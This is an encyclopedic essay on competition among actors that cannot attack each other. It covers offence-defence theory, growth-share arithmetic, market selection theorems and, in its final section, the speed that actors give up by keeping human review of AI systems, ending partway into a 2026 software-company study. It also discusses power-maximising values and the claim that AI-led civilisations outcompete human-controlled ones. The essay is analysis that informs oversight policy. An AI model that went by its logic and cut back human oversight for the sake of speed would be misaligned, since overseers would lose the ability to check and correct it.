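# Competition among actors who cannot attack each other

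## What remains of competition when attack is ruled out

Competition among actors who cannot attack each other is a problem in the study of long-term futures that draws on the theory of international security and the study of biological and cultural evolution. The actors may be states, companies, or organisations that AI systems largely run. The problem assumes that protection has become so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer, sabotage or coerce anybody else, and that no single power rules over them all. This sets aside much of the worry about a world of many such actors, which is that the strong will conquer the weak. The question is whether groups that make sacrifices for safety, or for other things they value, still lose out to groups that make none.

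Defence dominance means that protecting something requires far fewer resources than taking or destroying it. A secure actor is a state, company or other group with people and holdings that rivals cannot take, destroy or coerce. Restraint means forgoing growth or power for the sake of safety or values. Examples are a government that accepts delays so that people can check its AI systems' decisions, and a company that closes on a holy day.

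### The offence-defence balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea of an offence-defence balance in 1978. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defence has it when the opposite is true. Jervis wanted to explain the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. He asked how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked.

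Whether an arms race dies down or escalates depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar of its rival's arms. Suppose it must spend fifty cents. If one state adds 100 million dollars' worth of arms, its neighbour can restore its own safety with 50 million. If that alarms the first state, it needs only 25 million more, and so on. The additions sum to 200 million and the race ends. If offsetting a dollar cost $1.20, each round would be larger than the last, and only agreement, bankruptcy or war would end the race. (The figures are illustrative; Jervis made the argument in words.) The advantage of striking first matters in a crisis, because a nervous government has a reason to strike first if the first blow decides the war.

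The offence-defence balance is a ratio of costs, so a rich enough attacker can win even when the balance favours defence. Guive Assadi observes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the more technology favours defence, the more one actor would have to outgrow everyone else to overwhelm them. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and he imagines a comparable jump raising some country's share from 15 per cent to 95. That country would have nineteen times the resources of the rest of the world combined. By a crude calculation that assumes both sides spend the same fraction of their output, attack would have to cost more than nineteen times as much as defence for the defenders to hold out.

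Jervis thought geography and technology set the balance between attack and defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants people to shift it deliberately towards defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect and discourage those that make attack easier. As historical evidence, he cites Switzerland and the hill peoples of upland Southeast Asia, who kept their independence in large part because mountains are hard to invade. He describes the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite of a governance utopia. He favours conditions that make voluntary trade easy and invasion difficult. His cases show that the two can coexist, but because he picked places where mountains helped, they can't show how often mountains failed to.

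Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), imagines life in such a world. In 2042 a new virus reaches a city. A day after its genetic sequence is known, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Filtered air slows its spread, and it dies out if about 60 per cent of people follow a basic routine of wearing masks and staying home. Nobody has to find out who released it, if anyone did. The essay also explains why easy defence and the absence of a world ruler tend to go together. Where attack is easy, someone can offer himself as the protector and then stay in power permanently.

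Wealth might also weaken the motive for attack. Assadi cites the engineer Eric Drexler to support the idea that if people value each extra unit of wealth less as they get richer, very rich rivals should prefer a safe bargain to a dangerous gamble for more. In a passage Assadi quotes, Ben Garfinkel points out that a rich neighbour is also more worth robbing, but he thinks the value people place on extra wealth falls quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. This depends on present human appetites, which whoever makes the decisions later might not share.

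### What counts as attack

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* uses "attack" broadly, to mean acting against others' interests in a way that they feel they must answer. That definition works well enough for a programme of protective technology, but it is too broad for asking which competition remains without attack. A baker who halves the price of bread acts against the interests of every other baker in town, and they feel they must answer. It is better to define an attack more narrowly, as taking or destroying what another actor holds, or threatening to do so in order to make that actor obey.

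Threats belong in the definition because they can work without conquest. North Korea has about one-twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than one-twentieth of its political influence, which Assadi attributes to nuclear weapons and to the artillery that could strike Seoul. This kind of leverage would not exist in a world of secure actors.

Breaking into a company's computers to copy its designs is a less clear-cut case, but it is still an attack. The company keeps its designs but loses control of its machines and the exclusive use of an idea. Rivals can end that exclusivity without any intrusion, by taking apart a product they bought, hiring an engineer who has left, or working out the same idea themselves. So even perfect computer security would only partly protect a technological lead.

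A blockade is also an attack, since it uses force against people who were willing to trade. It is hard to defend against because protecting the homeland doesn't protect ships at sea. Jervis gives the example of Britain, an island that lost some of its natural safety once it depended on colonies and imports. It then needed a navy strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, but that navy also threatened every other state with valuable trade. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposes self-sufficiency as a remedy. He counts tools for living without long supply chains as defensive technology, and thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation.

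Sanctions have effects similar to those of blockades but use different means. A state that refuses to sell to a rival, or persuades others to refuse, takes nothing the rival already has. Sanctions therefore count as competition, though they can be harsh when the refusing side is the only source of a vital part. Freezing a rival's bank deposits is different because it takes something the rival already has. An actor that wants to be secure in the strict sense therefore cannot keep much of its wealth where another government can reach it.

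Buying land from its owner is trade, but a payment is an attack when the person paid is selling something that belongs to someone else. A guard who takes money to leave the gate open does this, and so does a minister who takes money to sign away a province. Defending against such bribery mostly means watching one's own people, and there is little reason to expect that to become easy just because missiles have become easy to shoot down.

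Mass persuasion is the hardest case to classify. Buterin separates "cyber defence" from "info defence" by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. They agree quickly about a stolen password but may never agree about a campaign of messages. Fraud and impersonation are attacks because they win consent by hiding what people are consenting to. Open argument is not an attack, however much of it there is. Yet a population that has changed its mind can hand over everything its defences protected, without any breach. Anyone who claims that secure actors are safe from their rivals has to specify whether such a loss counts against that claim.

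Jervis wrote that if force became unusable, states would feel less restrained in using other instruments against each other, but that those instruments are rarely powerful enough to threaten the vital interests of a major state. He was judging the trade policy and propaganda of the 1970s. A small country with one supplier of energy, or a company with one supplier of chips, has more to fear from such instruments.

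A government can also define security so broadly that no defence can provide it. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who in 1930 included the world's respect for France and the maintenance of its economic interests in his definition. Under such a definition, a government can lose its security merely because a neighbour prospers.

### Growth, arms and technology

Defences stop a rival from taking a factory but not from building ten more, so economic growth is the plainest form of competition that survives. The actor that saves more, works longer or gives up fewer profitable practices grows faster, and the others hold a shrinking share of the total even if their own holdings stay the same or increase. Those others are outcompeted in the relative sense. An actor is outcompeted in the absolute sense when it loses what it holds, in the extreme case until it goes extinct. Buterin is confident in defence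 but gloomy about relative competition. In *My techno-optimism* he expects that in a universe with any degree of competition, civilisations whose humans take a back seat to AI would outperform those whose humans insist on control. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and his reason is that a human giving orders to a superintelligent machine would be less intelligent and know less than the machine.

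Actors also keep producing arms, even though nobody can use them to any effect. However cheap defence is, an actor that stops maintaining its defences while others build weapons will eventually cease to be secure. In the fifty-cent example, the arms race dwindles on the assumption that governments have what Jervis called reasonable requirements for security. A government that wants a very large margin, or mistakes its neighbour's shield for preparation to attack, can keep the race going long after the cost ratio should have ended it.

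Actors would also still compete in developing technology, because the ratio itself depends on it. A defence that works today may be useless against something a rival invents next year, so even an actor that only wants to be left alone has to follow its rivals' research, and probably do some of its own. In *d/acc*, Buterin rejects the idea of stopping progress altogether, partly for this kind of reason. He writes that unless a totalitarian power enforces the halt, "not advancing is unstable", because whoever cheats most, and finds deniable ways of advancing anyway, gets ahead. He grants that holding back has worked in places, such as European food standards and, so far, nuclear non-proliferation, but adds that such strategies cannot work forever. The incentive to cheat is real, but "forever" is a strong claim to base on it, given that one of his own counterexamples concerns the most powerful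 weapons there are.

Defences, finally, protect only what somebody already holds. Where resources have no owner yet, growth can also mean getting there first.

### Selection and pressure

Competition can change the world in two ways that people often confuse. Competitive selection is a shift in who holds resources and influence, caused by differences in growth or survival. Competitive pressure is the incentive for an actor to change its behavior now because it expects to fall behind otherwise.

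Assadi's main historical example, the spread of farming, involved both selection and pressure. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than foraging does, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died, or took up farming. The deaths and departures were selection, and the conversions were at least partly a response to pressure. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than foragers, so it is doubtful that most people would have chosen the change if given the choice. Force caused much of the change, so this example is not enough to determine what would happen behind secure borders.

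Competitive pressure can do all its harm before anyone's share of output changes. Suppose two impregnable islands produce the same amount, keep a weekly day of rest, and grow by 2 per cent a year. A politician on the western island proposes to abolish the day of rest, which would raise growth there to 3 per cent. The eastern government calculates that after ten years its share of the islands' combined output would have fallen from 50 per cent to a little under 48, and would keep falling. It immediately abolishes its own day of rest, and the western island, seeing this, goes ahead. Ten years later each island still produces exactly half of the combined output, so the output figures don't show that both have lost a day of rest they valued.

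Selection can also happen without pressure. If the eastern islanders do not mind having a smaller share, they feel no pressure and keep their day of rest, but their share still shrinks each year. Defence removes one good reason for minding, the fear that a larger neighbour will take the island, but it does not stop faster growers from gaining share.

Whether selection matters more than choice and imitation probably depends on the time scale. Assadi, following work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does, since many practices survive despite harming those who follow them. His example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, to the detriment of their energy supply and health. One explanation is that technology changes too fast for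 selection to take full effect, because new machines arrive before the practices suited to the old ones have spread everywhere. Assadi warns that selection may have enough time if technical change eventually slows. On this view, the last two centuries are weak evidence that restraint can last.

### What agreement can cure

The two islands are in a multipolar trap, in which each actor does what benefits it individually and all end up worse off by their own standards. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In 2020, Dafoe drew attention to value erosion, the loss of things people care about because competition rewards those who give them up. Assadi uses "value erosion" only for cases in which competitive pressures permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could have achieved, and he leaves open whether a future that nobody chose would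 be that bad.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that this way of talking mixes up two problems, and that Alexander's essay does not separate them well enough. One is that competition sometimes produces a result that is worse for every participant than another they could have had. In an arms race, the standard example, each side would prefer that both had smaller arsenals and spent the savings on something else. Everyone therefore has a reason to sign an agreement that prevents this result and to want the agreement to hold, though making it hold may be very hard. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such problems, partly because better technology might make promises easier to verify and keep.

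His other problem arises when certain values carry a built-in disadvantage. This is easiest to see by starting with what he and others call the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that actors with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals and so keep their share. Imagine someone who wants to fill the world with happiness competing against a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both first need resources, which they can gather in the same way, and they differ only in how they later use them. If all rivalries were like this, good values would be no disadvantage in competition.

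The assumption fails if some rival has power-maximising values, wanting growth and control for their own sake and never diverting resources to anything else. Carlsmith's example is an actor that settles galaxies and burns up each one to reach the next 1 per cent faster. Even the paperclip machine would not do this, because it wants the galaxies for paperclips. Carlsmith also lists more familiar disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or steal, looking after frail human beings, working to keep one's values from drifting, and stopping to think while others press on.

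A treaty to restore the day of rest makes both sides better off if the western islanders loved that day as much as the easterners did, but it offers the westerners nothing if they value only output. The easterners could pay them to rest, but the payment would come out of eastern output and would have to compensate the westerners every year for the growth they gave up.

Carlsmith's answer to built-in disadvantages is to constrain the competition by preventing power-maximising values from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. He finds this frightening because it calls for a great deal of control over what others may become, but he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it. Defence dominance makes this harder, because constraining an actor against its will takes coercion, and nobody can coerce a secure actor. The defences that let a restrained community keep its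 day of rest would also protect a power-maximiser. Others could still refuse to trade with it, or act before it becomes secure.

How worrying this is depends on whether such actors would ever appear. Carlsmith concedes that the strategy-stealing assumption is easy to argue against if the critic may pick, from all possible values, whichever would do best against one's own. Real competition might never involve so wide a range. He replies that an actor that starts to value growth slightly for its own sake may gain slightly by it, so values could gradually drift that way without anyone setting out to build a pure power-maximiser.

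The main dispute is whether anything short of a world ruler could restrain competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, can stop selection. Assadi thinks that strong agreements among many powers might also do it, as might defences strong enough for a community to ignore its competitors and still decide its own future. He credits Carl Shulman (2012) with the argument, elaborated by Paul Christiano (2013), that groups whose values put them at a competitive disadvantage can compete as hard as anyone while they are in danger and pursue those values once they are safe. This may require people willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the distant future, and Assadi is not sure there will be enough of them.

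## How a faster-growing actor gains share without taking anything

An actor's share of the world's wealth is what it holds divided by what everybody holds. Write s for the share, g for the actor's growth rate and ḡ for the average growth rate, in which each actor counts in proportion to its share. Then

ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)

An actor's share changes each year by that share multiplied by the gap between the actor's growth rate and the average. Biologists use the same equation for competing strains of an organism. If one of the two islands keeps its day of rest and grows at 2 per cent while the average is 2.5 per cent, its share falls from 50 per cent to 49.75 per cent in the first year.

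If two actors' growth rates differ by d, the ratio of their holdings changes by a factor of e^(dt) over t years, whatever the other actors do.

Suppose a bloc of countries that practise restraint holds 90 per cent of the world's wealth and grows at 1 per cent a year, while its rivals grow at 3 per cent. The ratio of the bloc's wealth to its rivals' starts at nine to one and shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, so the two sides are equal after ln 9 / 0.02, or about 110 years. By then the bloc's wealth has tripled and its rivals' has grown 27-fold. After another 110 years the bloc's share has fallen to 10 per cent, although it has nine times its original wealth.

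The bloc's share falls so slowly at first that the later decline is hard to foresee. It loses less than a fifth of a percentage point in the first year and still has 86 per cent after twenty years. The fall is fastest around parity, at half a percentage point a year.

Now suppose that the rivals' economy doubles every year and that restraint lowers the bloc's growth rate by a tenth. The growth rates differ by about 0.069, and the rivals catch up after about 32 years. This is much sooner than in the first example, but by then the bloc's holdings have grown nearly 400 million-fold and its rivals' about 3.5 billion-fold. In general, if restraint reduces the growth rate by a fraction c, the rivals must multiply their wealth by 9^(1/c) to catch a bloc that starts at nine times their size. That is 27-fold when c is two-thirds, as in the first example, and 3.5 billion-fold when c is a tenth.

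Physical limits might stop growth before then. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on AI and economic power, notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the rivals had to stop after growing a billionfold, the bloc would still hold about 53 per cent of the total at that point. It might then regain share by growing towards the same limit, if nobody else had claimed the resources it needed.

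Growth would still be limited if actors expanded into space. Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, whereas an unconstrained population can grow exponentially. The volume within reach grows as the cube of time, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. An actor whose growth rate was always a tenth lower than its rival's would therefore lose ground very slowly. If it held a nine-to-one lead, the time since expansion began would have to increase about 1,500-fold before the rival caught up.

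### Costs that compound and costs that don't

These examples assume that restraint lowers the rate of growth, but it might only lower the level of output. Suppose that checking the decisions of AI systems reduces the bloc's output by a tenth, but that technology drives all growth and improves at the same pace everywhere. The bloc then produces 81 units instead of 90, while its rivals produce 10. Its share of output drops from 90 per cent to 89 and stays there. If the checking instead reduced the bloc's growth rate by a tenth, its share would eventually fall to almost nothing.

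The kind of loss an actor suffers from restraint depends on where its growth comes from. If growth comes from new ideas that arrive however much the actor produces, a weekly day of rest reduces output by at most about a seventh. If growth comes from reinvesting output, as when factories build more factories, an actor that produces a seventh less also has a seventh less to invest, and it falls further behind every year. It can keep its share by investing a larger fraction of its output and accepting lower living standards. This takes patience, and it is the trade-off that Shulman and Christiano had in mind for groups whose values reduce their output.

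Automation probably moves economies from the first case towards the second. Today a country cannot manufacture workers, however much it produces. If machines could do all the work, a country could use its output to buy more labour directly, and the losses from a practice that now reduces output by a fixed share might begin to compound. Evidence that existing regulations have only modest effects on growth would then be a poor guide to the effects of similar regulations in an automated economy.

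Copying can limit how much share a slower-growing actor loses. Suppose the restrained bloc improves its productivity by 1 per cent a year on its own, while its rivals improve theirs by 3 per cent. The bloc also copies its rivals, and it has more to copy the further behind it is. Say copying adds 2 percentage points to its growth when the rivals are twice as productive, and proportionally less when the gap is smaller. The gap then stops widening once the rivals are twice as productive, because both sides are improving at 3 per cent. If the sides started out equally productive and the bloc's economy was nine times as large because it had more people and land, its share would fall from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent and go no lower.

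So the spread of technology can keep a slower-growing actor a steady proportion behind its rivals instead of ever further behind, but only if the actor is willing to use what it copies. A bloc that falls behind because it does too little research can import the results of other people's research, but one that falls behind because it refuses to hand certain decisions to machines can't improve those decisions by importing better machines.

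### When larger economies grow faster

In all the cases so far, each actor's growth rate was independent of its size. Forethought's essay considers what would happen if growth depended on size. In recent history growth has been roughly exponential, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years, and countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do both cognitive and physical work. Output could then produce more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would rise. The essay acknowledges that most economists expect no large acceleration, and it presents its conclusions as tentative.

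Its simplest model has no trade and no copying between countries. A country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice the size grows twice as fast.

If two countries start with 60 and 40 per cent of total output, and the larger grows at 3 per cent a year at first and the smaller at 2, the larger has 90 per cent after about 31 years and 99 per cent after about 33. By then its output has increased almost 200 times, while the smaller country's has nearly tripled. The formula gives an infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. Forethought estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for a leader to reach the vast majority of world output this way. It considers it plausible that, at the limits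 of technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks.

In this model, a country that suffers a one-time loss keeps falling further behind. If two countries are equal and one loses a tenth of its output in the first year, it grows more slowly than its rival from then on because it is smaller. By the time the rival's output approaches infinity, its own has grown only tenfold.

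A large actor can also restrain itself without losing share. Suppose restraint cuts the growth rate of the bloc with 90 per cent to a third of what an unrestrained economy of the same size would have. Because the bloc is nine times as large as its rivals combined, it still grows three times as fast as they do, and its share rises. Accelerating growth therefore endangers a small restrained group but favours a large restrained coalition, as long as the coalition holds together and its technology does not leak.

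Trade changes the model considerably, because countries that trade grow as a unit. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, and if it went alone, the countries with the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much between them, and one country might get there through a lead in AI. Forethought cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the industrial revolution and calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio between the United States and everyone else, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent.) Britain also used a navy and an empire against others, so we can't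 tell from its rise how far a country would get by growth alone.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Chip production depends on steps in many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chipmaking machines. Forethought answers that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third and still leave the leader with more than half of world output. A leader that could credibly threaten to end trade might get terms that preserved its lead, or it could withdraw gradually. If the economy soon doubled every year or faster, a brief period of slower growth would matter little. But the argument depends on everyone suffering about equally. A leader that lacked one vital input might lose far more than its partners, and its threat would then be weak.

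Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century because they could adopt technologies that others had developed. In AI, according to the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce merely by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its outputs, and those who buy a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

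To stop all this, a leader would have to forbid its own companies to make profitable sales. Forethought expects the pressure to sell to be strong, because AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of those are abroad. An American AI system might show German workers how to build better robots in an existing German factory. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would any robots they built. If only one American company could offer the service, it might keep most of the gains, but if several competed, most might go to the German manufacturers.

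In a world of secure actors, the leader could more easily keep its knowledge from rivals, since spying and hacking count as attacks and would fail. Rivals could still learn through sales, emigration and independent discovery. A reader replying to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even these leaks would stop if AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and it would be easy to stop the systems from leaking them. On that view, a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument addresses leaked knowledge better than sold products, because a small nation would need materials from others and would have to sell them something in return.

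Allies might also hesitate because of the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and a single country can stop its own regions from splitting off.

A country or bloc that wants to outgrow the others this way must meet demanding conditions. It needs more than half of world output, the willingness to give up income, enough internal discipline to refuse profitable trade, and success in containing its technology. Forethought thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends present export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try. An actor that gained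 a temporary lead this way could make it permanent by using it to claim resources in space.

Forethought thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended. The world has about 400 trillion dollars of productive capital. A company that acquired 1 trillion dollars' worth and doubled it every month would have 512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so it thought the company would probably fail. It later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already gone through a period of rapid self-improvement. A company can control its own sales better than a government can control a country's,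 but governments would have strong reasons to intervene. If the company were a secure actor, governments could refuse to deal with it but could not stop it by force.

### Losing wealth through voluntary trade

Wealth can also move from one actor to another when their economies are equally productive. Economists call this market selection, and have studied it mostly to find out whether markets weed out people who make mistakes.

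The idea goes back to Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian argued that an economist can predict which firms will last even if the firms don't aim for maximum profit or understand their situation. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. After a while, the only travellers still moving will be on that road. A firm's survival depends on the profits it actually makes, and those depend on being better than its actual competitors. "As in a race," he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Restraint therefore puts no competitor at a disadvantage to the others if all of them practise it.

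*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), however, describes a later model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly go bankrupt in the end. They pay out too much to survive a long run of losses, and after enough time nearly all the surviving firms may be of other kinds. In another model, by Blume and Easley, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones because the prices that determine whether a firm is profitable change as capital moves between firms.

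The clearest results concern investors. In 1992 Blume and Easley compared traders who all save by the same rule. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises their result: traders who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the most successful traders need not be the best predictors. Sandroni then showed, for a standard model of an asset market in which some traders have correct expectations, that among equally patient traders only those with correct expectations survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to every Pareto-optimal allocation (one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) in an economy of bounded size. That includes any competitive equilibrium with complete markets.

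Markets are complete when people can trade claims on goods at every future date and in every possible circumstance. The theory also assumes that everyone honours every contract, that nobody steals, and that each trader receives some income in every period, forever. Even so, the theorem implies that some traders will consume almost nothing in the long run.

A patient actor can gain share by trading with an impatient one. Suppose two traders each receive 50 units of food a year in an economy that never grows. The patient one values next year's satisfaction at 98 per cent of this year's, and the impatient one at 96 per cent. Both value consumption logarithmically, so an extra unit matters less the more they already have. The impatient trader sells claims on her future income in order to eat more now. At first she consumes about 67 of the 100 units. After 34 years the two consume equal amounts,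 after a century she consumes about 20 units, and after two centuries about 3. Her land still yields 50 units a year, but by then she owes nearly all of that food to the patient trader.

Mistaken beliefs have the same effect. Suppose two equally patient traders bet each year on a fair coin, and one of them believes that heads has a 60 per cent chance. Her wealth relative to the other trader's is multiplied by 1.2 when heads comes up and by 0.8 when tails does. After one of each, it is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so her relative wealth falls by about 2 per cent a year on average. She accepts every bet because the odds look favourable to her.

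Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two effects in what they call a survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor (0.98 or 0.96 above) and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. In their bounded economy with complete markets, any trader whose index is below the highest one present vanishes, meaning her consumption tends to zero. Believing that an event has a 60 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 per cent lowers the index by about 0.020, almost exactly as much as having a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.98. A patient trader can therefore survive with false beliefs and drive out a better-informed but less patient one. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in this setting.

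An actor that keeps more possibilities open can lose share simply because it learns more slowly. Among equally patient traders who all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and their share of wealth falls toward zero. This selection is far weaker, however, because the loss doesn't compound at a steady rate. With one additional quantity to estimate, a trader's relative wealth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so the number of observations must quadruple for that wealth to halve.

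The loss in these models differs from the loss in a multipolar trap because there was no alternative that both traders would have preferred at the time. The impatient trader preferred her early feast to her later income when she made the deal, though her later self and her descendants may regret it.

### Where the selection theorems fail

In Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, the index for an economy that grows without limit also depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a trader gets richer. A trader who is quickly satisfied sees little point in saving for a future in which she will be rich anyway, so she loses share to traders who are harder to satisfy, though she may still grow richer. This is a problem for the hope that rich actors will stop fighting because extra wealth means little to them, since the same trait that makes them peaceful would also reduce their share.

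However, an actor with a shrinking share of a growing total may still consume more over time. If the two traders from the food example lived in an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the impatient one's consumption would eventually grow at about 1 per cent a year while her share approached zero. The restrained bloc is in a similar position.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result. In an example from the same survey, two traders can buy only one asset. One correctly believes that it doubles his money each period, and the other wrongly believes that it triples hers. The optimist saves more because she expects a better return, and no asset lets the first trader bet against her error, so her share of their combined wealth rises from half to more than 98 per cent in ten periods. Coury finds more generally that, whatever the traders' discount factors, a range of beliefs survives in incomplete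 markets, including some that never converge on the truth. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) show that the outcome also depends on which assets each trader is allowed to trade. Real markets are incomplete, so the theorems are better evidence that selection can work through voluntary trade than that it will favour the well informed.

Uninformed traders can also learn from prices. If market prices reveal everything informed traders know, being informed brings no advantage. Blume and Easley cite a model by Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and the uninformed survive. The uninformed are like a country that copies technology without paying for the research.

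Condie, whose work the 2008 survey describes, studied cautious traders, who consider a range of possible probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, they can survive alongside traders with correct beliefs, but they don't influence prices. If it does face risk, they lose share to the other traders, who are paid for bearing it.

But taking more risk doesn't guarantee survival, even when it brings higher average returns. Suppose the restrained bloc's rivals grow at 3 per cent in normal years, but each has a 1 per cent chance every year of an accident that destroys nine-tenths of what it has. Over a long period a typical rival then grows at only about 0.7 per cent a year, less than the bloc's 1 per cent. In this case the bloc wins because of the same safety measures that slow it down in normal years.

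The number of rivals complicates this. Averaged over a very large group, the same rivals grow at about 2.1 per cent, because a lucky few escape accidents and become enormous. DeLong and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that overconfident investors could thrive as a group even though each one was likely to fail. Blume and Easley replied that in any finite group every such investor's share eventually goes to zero, so the group's share does too. They are right about the long run, but with thousands of reckless rivals the decline could take a very long time, and the restrained bloc might be a small minority in the meantime.

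The assumption that matters most for secure actors is that contracts can be enforced. The impatient trader can sell her income from a century ahead only because the buyer is confident of collecting it. Courts enforce such contracts within a country, so people and ordinary companies can lose nearly everything by trade. But nobody can force a secure state to pay, so it could stop handing over the harvest whenever it liked. Lenders who foresaw this would lend it little more than it would repay to keep its access to credit.

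A state could still sell the land itself. Once the buyer occupied the land and could defend it, the seller could not take it back. A state that expected its future governments to be less patient could forbid such sales in its constitution, or limit how much those governments may borrow. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs leave people better off when they disagree about the future.

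## Delegating to AI and cutting oversight as competitive advantages

Machines are faster than people at a growing number of tasks, so an actor can gain speed by delegation, which means handing work or decisions from people to AI systems. Oversight means that people check what the systems do and can stop or correct it. This takes human time, so an actor that insists on it gives up some of that speed. Oversight is unusual among the forms of restraint that might reduce a secure actor's share, because researchers have begun to measure how much an actor loses by it.

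### How human review limits speed

Suppose a project takes a team 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go on checking the work done in the other 90. AI then learns to do the 90 hours of work 50 times faster, in 1.8 hours, but people still do the checking. The project now takes 11.8 hours, so the team is about 8.5 times as fast as before. If AI did the checking too, at the same speed, the project would take 2 hours and the team would be 50 times as fast. In general, if a fraction h of the work stays human and AI does the rest s times faster,

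speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and first used it to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, which is 10 in this example, however good the AI becomes.

A rival with no human review is faster by a factor of 1 − h + hs. With a tenth of the work still human, this gives:

| AI's speed on the work it does | Speed-up with human review | Speed-up without | Rival's advantage |
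|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 50 times | 8.5 | 50 | 5.9 |
| 500 times | 9.8 | 500 | 50.9 |

An actor gives up little by requiring human review when AI is twice as fast as people, but a great deal when AI is 500 times as fast. As AI improves, the actor therefore falls further behind a rival that reviews less, even if the rival becomes no more reckless. An actor could adopt a review rule when it has little effect and find a few years later that the same rule blocks nearly everything it could gain from AI.

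The formula overstates the problem in some ways. It describes a single project from start to finish, but a team waiting for a reviewer can start another project. An organisation can also hire more reviewers or check selectively. If people examined only a tenth of the work they used to examine, review would take 1 hour instead of 10, the project would take 2.8 hours, and the speed-up would be about 36. That keeps most of the speed, but the quality of the check then depends on the method for choosing what to examine.

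The formula also leaves out mistakes. Suppose that without human review one project in ten goes badly wrong and needs 100 hours of repairs. The team without review then takes 12 hours per project on average, slightly longer than the careful team's 11.8. In that case review saves time, and a rival that cared only about speed would do it too. Oversight puts an actor at a disadvantage only to the extent that it exceeds the checking its rivals also find worthwhile.

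### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within twelve months by using AI. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

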